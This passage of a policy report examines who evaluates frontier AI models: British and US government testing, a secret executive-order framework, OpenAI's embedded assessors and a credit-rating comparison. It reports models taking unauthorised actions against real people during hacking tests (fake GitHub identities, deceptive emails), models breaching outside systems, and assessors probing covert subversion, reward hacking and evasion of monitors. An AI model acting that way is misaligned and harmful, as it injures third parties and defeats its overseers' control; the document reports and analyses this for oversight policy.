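Britain mostly avoided this dependence by hiring its own testers. Its AI Security Institute also built Inspect, a free set of tools for writing and running evaluations. Startups anywhere can use Inspect without a government selecting them first, whereas DualChem's questions are private.

The AI Security Institute sees a role for outsiders because it thinks the science improves as more parties attempt rigorous evaluations, and it tries to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. It considers national security the area where government testers can contribute most, because they can use information that private firms lack. Its published account of its methods explains how it picks models and risks to test, but not how it picks any outside firms it pays, so it gives the US government no selection procedure to copy.

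Its budget has not guaranteed it access to models either. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing before the model's release on 1 September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models abroad until American authorities had tested them. Although Britain tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, these cases suggest that even a well-funded tester depends on the cooperation of developers and, when the developers are foreign, of another government.

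A government body that runs its own tests also bears the risks. In July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while the British institute was testing their hacking ability. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

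Those controls are a form of containment, close to what containment startups sell. It is not public whether the institute will buy any of them or write its own software. The incident shows how a government that invests in measuring models can end up needing to contain them, so firms that measure models and firms that contain them are not always competing for the same money.

### Classified tests under the June order

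Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. It also directed them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST, the institute's parent, has only a consulting role.

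The process has several steps:

1. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it qualifies.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.
4. The partners get the model early, mainly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.
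5. The developer releases the model more widely if it wants to.

The 30 days in the Federal Register text come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If the government has a model for 30 days and the partners then have it for another 30, a company that is not a partner waits 60 days. The order limits the government's period but does not specify a length for the partners'.

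A private evaluator like Scale has no obvious place in this benchmarking. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* includes a comment from their colleague Theo Bearman that the benchmarking is "entirely government-internal". Bearman doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number of new models, and suggested standards under which qualified outsiders could get access and share the work. The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should carry out technical tasks such as building the tests.

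Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (Forlini, 2026). It was still confidential in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted Astra.

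| Part of the process | Who decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Nothing; the tests are classified |
| Which models qualify | The NSA's director | No definition or threshold |
| Who becomes a trusted partner | The developer and the government together | No criteria and no list |
| Results of a review | The government, with the developer | Only what either side chooses to release |

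Nolan learned some of the framework's contents from people familiar with the process. It apparently covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Neither condition was clearly defined, according to a person who knew about the briefing. Companies were to submit models nearly ready for release, and various officials would review them.

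During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments that log access in detail, and even the developer's own employees would face limits on using them. If the government or the developers buy the isolated systems and logging from outside, the framework could create business for containment startups, but the work could just as easily go to a large cloud company that already runs classified systems. No supplier is publicly known.

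### Who gets early access

Before the order, developers decided who could use their most powerful models early. Anthropic did this for its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. By July, two people familiar with the matter were telling CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that it did not provide approvals for releases by private companies. Both statements could be true, since a government can decide who gets early access to a model without controlling its public release.

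The circulating figure of about 100 organisations with early access can't be verified without a list, and it may mix two groups. Anthropic had shared Mythos with 50 organisations in the spring, before the June order, and wanted to add 70 more, for a total of 120. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House opposed the addition, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all. Anthropic chose these organisations to use one model, and they may differ from the partners that developers and officials chose together under the order.

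Public information doesn't show whether Scale or any containment startup is among the partners. The order's purpose suggests other kinds of organisation. Its section on defending networks gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that could benefit from access to powerful models. Security companies that protect such operators are also plausible partners. A startup that isolates AI agents would have to persuade officials that its work belongs in the same category.

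It would have a decent argument. Two hypothetical startups sell software that keeps AI agents inside a customer's approved systems. A new model is better at finding ways out, and each firm needs 21 days with it to find and fix its product's weaknesses. One firm is a trusted partner and gets the model 30 days before release, so it is ready nine days early. The other starts on release day, so for three weeks its customers must either postpone using the model or run it behind software that nobody has tested against it, and some of them will switch vendors.

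The second firm would lose those customers even if its software were better, so repeated early access could entrench its rival. A single 21-day delay might not matter much, but if developers released a major model every three months and the same firm always got it first, the delays would add up to 84 days a year. The favoured firm could then truthfully advertise that it was ready for every release.

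In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called trusted-partner status possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme. When firms compete under unknown rules, those with lobbyists and contacts in the administration have an advantage, because they can find out informally what officials want. Small firms faced the same difficulty with Scale's 2025 agreement, but early access to a model is probably worth more than the right to help write a test.

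### The argument over secrecy

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation want the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable rules for AI, thinks companies may get away with too much, and complained that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, thinks officials may demand too much, and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Outsiders cannot check either concern while the framework is secret.

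Competitors also complain about who was included in the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that it largely left out developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argued that a handful of large companies could now act on standards that their rivals had to guess.

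"Cheat sheet" may overstate how much the large companies learned, because the people in the briefing did not get clear definitions of the main terms. But they learned who runs the process and what officials would like to receive, and they had a chance to object, all of which would be useful to a developer planning a release six months ahead.

It is less clear whether excluding open models from the framework helps or hurts the companies that make them. They avoid a 30-day wait and a review, which could help them catch up. But some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. As far as outsiders know, the framework does not certify anything, but Scale's use of "AISI-approved" in 2025 shows how quickly a company can turn contact with a government tester into a selling point.

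There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A published set of hacking exercises would soon end up in training data, and it would show hostile governments which weaknesses American officials worry about most. A developer in a hurry could also game a published threshold, for example by adjusting its model to score 59% on a known test if the line were 60%.

Discretion over partners also has advantages. Officials may know from intelligence that a company's network is compromised and be unable to say so. They may need to add a partner within days, when a model finds a flaw in software that only one company can repair. Hackers could also use a public list of partners to decide where to look for the most powerful unreleased models. Outsiders do make mistakes with such models. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after Irregular,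 an outside testing company, misconfigured a security evaluation and the model gained access to the internet.

These arguments justify keeping the tests and perhaps the partners' names secret, but they do much less to justify secret criteria. Officials could announce that a partner must protect critical infrastructure, pass a security inspection and report the flaws it finds, without revealing anything about the tests or who had applied. A rejected startup would then know what to improve, and would have grounds to complain if officials accepted a rival that met fewer of the conditions.

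There is some reason to worry about what officials might consider if their criteria are secret. Before Burns lost his job at the institute, White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. That was a decision about one appointment, and nobody has shown that officials chose or rejected a trusted partner for similar reasons. But without knowing the criteria, a firm whose ties officials disliked could not tell whether it had lost on the merits.

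Others would rather move the whole process to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under a civilian-led framework, said it belonged in such an agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The institute would be the obvious choice, but it had $10 million, an acting director and its own publishing halt. Without more money, moving the work there would make the process nominally more open but would probably make the testing worse.

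### Published criteria and federal research centres

The most detailed proposal for repairing the order as it stands came out on 9 October. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside in a position to catch errors. (The Treasury and CISA share in developing the tests, so the NSA does not set the standard alone, but its director does make the final decision.)

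Under the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what a partner does. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards for evaluating models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

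Unlike Scale, the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. They also have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

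The centres are not fully independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the centres and already pays them. A centre that criticised the NSA's choice of threshold would be criticising part of its main sponsor. This is a smaller problem than owning shares in a tested company, and such centres do sometimes give unwelcome advice. Still, it would be safer to let Congress see their assessments, or to have a civilian department appoint at least one centre.

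The two parts would have opposite effects on startups. Giving the assessments to research centres would exclude private evaluators of every size from that work, and the centres are also incumbents, with decades of government funding. Bearman's idea of letting any qualified third party test models would give new evaluators a better chance, though officials would need a way to check for conflicts like Scale's.

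Published criteria for partners would help a containment startup more, provided they described what a product must do. Twenty good engineers could meet a requirement to show that their product protects a hospital or a utility from an AI agent. A requirement for five years of classified contracts would be much easier for officials to verify, but it would exclude almost every company founded since ChatGPT came out.

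## The evaluators that AI companies chose for themselves

AI developers were choosing outside testers before the US government had an institute that could do so. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a March 2023 assessment of GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers, more than seven months before the Biden administration announced the institute. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company began supporting outside tests of early model versions with GPT-4.

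AI companies continued to work with evaluators they chose themselves after Scale's selection. METR published joint work with OpenAI on GPT-4.5 17 days after Scale's announcement, and joint work with Anthropic on Claude 3.7 in April 2025. OpenAI released its o3 model that same month. It told a Future of Life Institute safety survey (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) as testers it had worked with, alongside the American and British institutes. It did not name Scale, but it gave these names as examples rather than a full list.

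These testers saw frontier models early because developers let them, and the institute's choice of Scale apparently did not change that. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to let four organisations work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access to some of its internal models, staff and records.

### What led to the November agreements

Pressure on OpenAI grew after its agents breached Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the breach on site. They were first invited for two days, then invited back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents' traffic came to more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's August report, so each investigator would have had to read almost 4,000 a day to cover them all.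 They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or left out key details.

On 12 September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on independence followed six days later. OpenAI published its own preferences on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as four areas to test and seven principles for assessors, including giving the company time to fix what they find before they publish.

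At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI said the November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treated this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. That goes too far, since OpenAI wrote only that its work "also" supported the accord, and Altman made his pledge more than two weeks before the signing. The summer's incidents and competition with Anthropic explain the pledge better, although the accord may have made the pledge harder to drop.

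The accord is a weak guarantee of future assessments because it is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Meta, which also signed the accord, could hire Scale as its assessor unless the accord has rules about ownership.

### The four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI said the four organizations would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. Its general list of resources included source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. An assessor can test successive checkpoints to find when an unwanted behavior first appeared, which is impossible with only the finished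 model.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
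| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A sample of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

OpenAI included source code in its general list but did not name it among the items for Apollo, METR or Transluce. METR had argued in October that independent experimenters should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee would.

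Apollo has the largest team with a published size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days, against at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. They will try to answer four questions:

- Did training reward the model for subverting its developers' controls?
- Can tests provoke it to try?
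- Has it tried while OpenAI's own staff were using it?
- Would its written reasoning give it away?

Apollo also has commercial interests, because its website promotes a product called Watcher alongside its work on monitoring.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models. At OpenAI it will study one very large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader test of those monitors but have not settled its scope.

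Transluce, a tax-exempt nonprofit, will examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward in training without doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks, but Transluce and its staff will take no payment. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027.

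Goodfire is a startup that specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help debug models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company that could reject such an offer probably doesn't need to please OpenAI to survive. But if Goodfire helps to fix a model, it becomes a poor judge of that model's safety, because it would be assessing its own repairs.

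OpenAI had few evaluators to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has observed that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. OpenAI already knew some of the evaluators it chose well, having worked with METR since GPT-4 and with Apollo on several studies of whether models scheme against their developers. Past contact seems to have helped these evaluators, as it helped Scale with the institute, although they include nonprofits much smaller than Scale.

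### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic made its commitment first but does not appear to have published a list of embedded evaluators, as OpenAI has. METR would be an obvious candidate, given its history of joint work on Claude.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that by July 2025 Anthropic had given employee-level access to Greenblatt, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The entry is about access to models, so his access may not have included internal messages or meetings. Still, it suggests that a developer can trust an individual outsider with more access than a customer gets, at least when it knows the person.

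In October, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's programme would create meaningful oversight. That will depend largely on the programme's terms. OpenAI's experience shows how much a pledge can narrow once lawyers and security staff have to turn it into a contract.

### How this compares with Scale's access

Through the institute, Scale got advice from government specialists on what DualChem should cover. There is no public evidence that it also got unreleased models, training data or monitoring records.

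A chemistry benchmark does not need this kind of access, because Scale can ask a finished model 600 questions and mark the answers. This method works less well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who reads the whole record will notice.

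Records also help assessors find rare behaviour. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring once in every 10,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A company's log of 200,000 sessions would contain about 20 cases. If an assessor can read only 5,000 of those sessions, picked at random, the chance of finding at least one case is about 39%. Starting with the sessions that the company's monitors flagged would improve the odds, but it wouldn't help find the cases that the monitors missed, which are the ones METR wants to find.

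So the assessors OpenAI chose can investigate questions that Scale, as far as outsiders know, cannot. The institute could not have given Scale the same access itself, because testing is voluntary and each developer decides who gets access.

### How much the company controls

Critics mostly welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but objected to the terms. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce said its access was not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company hasn't approved.

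OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. That is reasonable for assessors who already know whom to ask, but it helps much less with problems they have never heard of, which outsiders often learn about through casual conversations.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was out of action for a week. Under its publication terms, Apollo can publish this if the logs it can see confirm it. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not that a monitor had failed.

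OpenAI can also ask for confidential material to be cut from the reports, although it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce faces a stricter limit because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be OpenAI's most capable models, and outsiders have no other way to examine them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings, so someone other than the company's managers will see them, but the public will not.

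Another important omission, which thezvi noted, is that none of the assessors in the four agreements will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. With such limits, even an excellent assessment could miss the problem most embarrassing to the company.

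OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, and all three criticised the new terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise an overpromise that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that shortly before he left, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access. Recently fired employees are not neutral, but Balesni's account fits the published terms. The firings apparently concerned information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, so the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

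Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors investigate, or set different terms for each. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. The objection to different terms is weaker, because an assessor that reviews test quality needs different material from one that studies a training run, and identical access for all four would probably mean less access for some.

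The point about the final say is harder to answer, because OpenAI picks the assessor, approves Transluce's individual staff and decides on requests for more access. According to the Associated Press, both OpenAI and Anthropic can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Refusing payment does not fully solve this, because Transluce hopes to build a larger programme of embedded evaluation and wants broader access in 2027. It therefore has something to lose if OpenAI dislikes its first report.

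Transluce will at least publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Scale's agreement with the institute has no known equivalent commitment, so the company's chosen assessors are more open about their terms than the government's.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Good access is of little use if the developer ignores the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published two days after OpenAI's announcement, is the most systematic attempt to find out how developers respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

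The team narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The team then searched for a specific and proportionate public response that the company explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

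For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, there was none. Governments did not do much more. The team found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed without saying so. A developer may not announce a fix, particularly if doing so would tell attackers where to look, or it may have found the same weakness in its own tests and see no reason to credit an outsider. But the share without a response would fall below half only if companies had made at least 65 unannounced fixes, more than twice the 25 responses the team could document. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

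These totals also combine evaluators that had a developer's cooperation with those that did not, so they can't show whether companies listen more to testers they chose. Companies might, because an embedded assessor can show an engineer the exact transcript in which a model misbehaved, and OpenAI's principles give the company time to fix problems before publication. But a company that controls the scope of an assessment can keep assessors away from problems it does not want to fix.

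The Belfer team favours formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and finance. In a simple version, each assessor's report would list every serious finding with the company's response and the date of any repair, and the assessor would return later to check. OpenAI could agree to this without giving anyone more access than they already have.

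### How containment startups reach frontier models

Some of the outside firms that developers allow to test their models also work on keeping AI systems within limits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes one developer's list of outside testers, several of them among the best known. Irregular tested whether a model could evade detection and attack simulated networks. Gray Swan's platform tested attempts to get round safeguards against bioweapons, as well as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. FAR.AI, a research organisation, also stress-tested the safeguards. Goodfire and Apollo can now be counted among the firms that do both kinds of work, since both have software for monitoring what a model does.

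Agreements with developers are the best-documented way for such firms to get access to a model before its release. The longest continuous access that any evaluator on that list received was between two and three weeks.

A startup without an agreement can still use models that are already public. METR evaluated two DeepSeek models in early 2025 without the company's involvement. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had released the weights of frontier models and that OpenAI offered the public a tool for training its models further. A firm that sells isolation software can put an open model inside its product and test whether the model can escape. It can do much the same with a closed model through paid access, though it cannot remove the developer's safeguards first. The main drawback is that the startup has to wait for a model's release.

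The government route is the least visible. No containment startup is publicly known to have received an unreleased model through NIST's consortium or as a trusted partner under the June 2026 order.

None of these firms is known to have said that it lost work because of Scale's selection. This is weak evidence that none did, because a small firm may not want to criticise an agency or a large company that could become a customer, and it would rarely know why a potential client didn't contact it. The services the firms sell are better evidence. Irregular and Gray Swan tested models for attacks and weak safeguards on behalf of large developers, so a startup selling general model tests to small developers was more likely than either of them to lose work to Scale.

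OpenAI's choices of assessor could harm containment startups more than the institute's choices could. Like trusted partners, OpenAI's assessors see models before their rivals do. Apollo could learn how an agent evades a monitor and improve its own product without disclosing anything confidential, and Goodfire could gain from running its platform on OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which may restrict how assessors use what they learn. But a private company has no duty to advertise these positions or consider other candidates, and a rejected startup has nobody to appeal to.

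### Larger vendors or better-specified tests

In 2026, misconfigured tests involving Irregular let models from several developers reach real systems. One possible response is to hire larger vendors, which plausibly have more money to pay for any damage. It is doubtful that having more staff to check tests would prevent such failures, since models also exceeded their limits in tests by Britain's well-staffed AI Security Institute.

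Better specifications address the problem more directly. Before a hacking test begins, the developer and the tester can agree on which addresses the model may contact, who monitors it and which conditions end the run. A harmless program can then try to reach the internet from the test network. If it succeeds, the network is not ready, regardless of who built it. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI promised to work on monitoring, stop conditions and faster notification, and said it would bring together other laboratories, government institutes and evaluators to strengthen shared practices.

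Stricter specifications could still favour large vendors if each tester has to meet them alone. An outside safety check that costs $50,000 adds 5% to the cost of a $1 million test but 50% to that of a $100,000 one. Shared test networks and free checking tools would lower that cost. Developers could pay for them, since their models are the ones escaping the test environment.

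## What other approval schemes did to competition

Scale's agreement with the institute is less than two years old, so it is too early to tell whether it will entrench the company, but some other schemes have longer records. US regulators have given certain credit rating agencies official status since 1975, and federal agencies have relied on approved assessors of cloud security for more than a decade. The Air Force's awards to small firms involve a different kind of selection, but economists have measured their effects unusually well. The main difference between these schemes and Scale's agreement is whether anyone had to use the chosen firms.

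| Scheme | Who can get in | Who has to use the chosen firms |
|---|---|---|
| Scale's 2025 agreement | One firm is known to have this role | Nobody; developers volunteer |
| Credit rating agencies | Since 2006, any agency that meets conditions set in law | Financial firms, where a rule or mandate depends on ratings |
| Cloud-security assessors | Any firm that passes an accreditor's checks | In practice, cloud companies that want federal customers |
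| Air Force small-business awards | Small firms that win a competition | Nobody; the Air Force pays the winners |
| State registers of AI auditors | Any auditor who qualifies | Developers, where a state requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028 |

### How credit ratings became official

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, Fitch and the firms that became Standard & Poor's (S&P) had sold ratings for decades before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, gave them a special status in 1975. That year the SEC revised its rule on how much capital brokers must keep to absorb losses. A broker could keep less capital for a bond with good ratings if those ratings came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization".

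Suppose a broker had to keep a cushion of $150,000 for a $1 million bond without ratings from recognised agencies, but only $50,000 for one with them. The broker would prefer the second bond because it would leave $100,000 more to use elsewhere. The bond's issuer would therefore have a good reason to pay a recognised agency, even if an unrecognised one did better analysis. Other rules, including the SEC's rule for money-market funds, later used the same category of recognised agencies.

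The SEC did not define the term or create a formal application process. Its staff recognised an agency by writing a letter saying they would not object if brokers used its ratings. They looked mainly at whether the market already accepted the agency nationally, which was hard for a newcomer to show when the rules gave the market a reason to ignore unrecognised agencies. The SEC recognised a few more agencies over the years, but they disappeared through mergers, leaving only the original three at the end of 2002.

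The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the letters with a register. An agency with three years' experience could apply to register for any of five classes of rating, usually with supporting statements from ten large investors, and the SEC had to respond by a deadline. Those statements were much easier to get than national acceptance. The SEC could still reject an agency that lacked the resources to do the work properly.

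New agencies joined the register quickly at first, but then almost none did. According to Private Banker International, the register reached ten agencies in November 2012, when the Mexican agency HR Ratings joined. It also had ten at the end of 2023.

### How concentrated the ratings market is

At the end of 2023, S&P had issued 49.96% of all outstanding credit ratings, Moody's 31.73%, Fitch 12.46% and the other seven agencies the remaining 5.85% (SEC, 2025). The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a newer staff report, from April 2026, but these shares move slowly and had hardly changed in the year before.

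The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and nine dwarfs scores much higher than one with ten equals. For the rating agencies:

49.96² + 31.73² + 12.46² + 3.00² + 1.43² + (five smaller squares) ≈ 3,670

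That is about what a market split equally among 2.7 firms would score. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers a market moderately concentrated from 1,500 to 2,500 and highly concentrated above 2,500. The FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* puts the British ratings market at 2,843, but its figures also cover ratings-related services, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

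Government bonds dominate the American total, because thousands of states, cities and school districts borrow money. They account for 76.8% of all ratings. The same calculation for each class gives quite different results:

| Class of rating | Share of the three largest agencies | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.86% | 4,270 |
| Corporate issuers | 86.35% | 2,910 |
| Financial institutions | 88.65% | 2,810 |
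| Insurance companies | 58.61% | 2,500 |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.24% | 2,170 |
| All classes except government | 78.6% | 2,300 |

A.M. Best, a medium-sized agency that specialises in insurance, has had more insurance ratings than any other agency in each of the past ten years. Two other medium-sized agencies, DBRS and KBRA, have about a third of the ratings of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. Evidently, agencies outside the big three can win business where they have particular expertise. Registration works the same way in every class of ratings, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between classes.

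### Approval or reputation?

The big three's share of outstanding ratings fell slowly after Congress opened the register, which suggests that scarce approval was not the only thing protecting them. They had 98.8% in 2007, 96% in the SEC's report for the year to mid-2012, which Inside Mortgage Finance summarised, and 94.15% in 2023. Their rivals' combined share grew almost fivefold over those 16 years, from 1.2% to 5.85%.

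Counting outstanding ratings hides some recent competition, because the total may still include a bond rated in 2010. Revenue is a more current measure, and the smaller agencies earned about 8% of it in 2023, up from about 6% in 2020. They also employed 19.2% of the analysts, so competing with the big three is evidently expensive.

The slow decline would fit with investors trusting the big three rating agencies for their work. The agencies' dominance also predates their official status, and a long record of past ratings helps investors see how often an agency has been wrong. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, and the three firms' share barely changed. Current regulation is therefore probably not the main reason they still dominate.

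However, past regulation may still be helping the older agencies. For more than three decades, the SEC's rules gave issuers a reason to pay recognised agencies, and each new rating lengthened those agencies' records. Investors also named the familiar agencies in their own rules. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, CalPERS, California's public pension fund, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes, and similar limits at state funds affect more than $1 trillion. KBRA complains that market conventions, including which ratings make a bond eligible for an index, favour the older agencies. KBRA has an interest in saying so, but such rules would continue to exclude rivals long after the regulation that encouraged them had ended.

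It is not possible to tell from the market shares how much each cause contributed. That would require comparing the three firms with similar agencies that the SEC never recognised, and few of those grew large enough. The best-supported reading is that approval strengthened a lead the three firms already had. Scale was also ahead before its agreement, but its approval came without a rule like the one for brokers. A good score on DualChem does not reduce anyone's capital requirement, and no regulator or pension fund is known to require a test by Scale. If one did, Scale's position would be much closer to that of the rating agencies.

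In Britain, an issuer that plans to hire two or more credit rating agencies should consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market, and record its decision if it chooses not to, according to the FCA. The market still became slightly more concentrated in 2024, with the concentration index rising from 2,789 to 2,843. This is only one year of data, but asking issuers to consider small agencies does not seem to change many decisions.

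### When independence rules hurt small firms

An SEC rule bars a credit rating agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The rule is meant to keep agencies from depending on the borrowers they rate. Moody's had $2.9 billion in ratings revenue in 2023, so a client would have to spend $290 million there to reach the limit. At an agency with $20 million in revenue, a client would reach it by spending $2 million.

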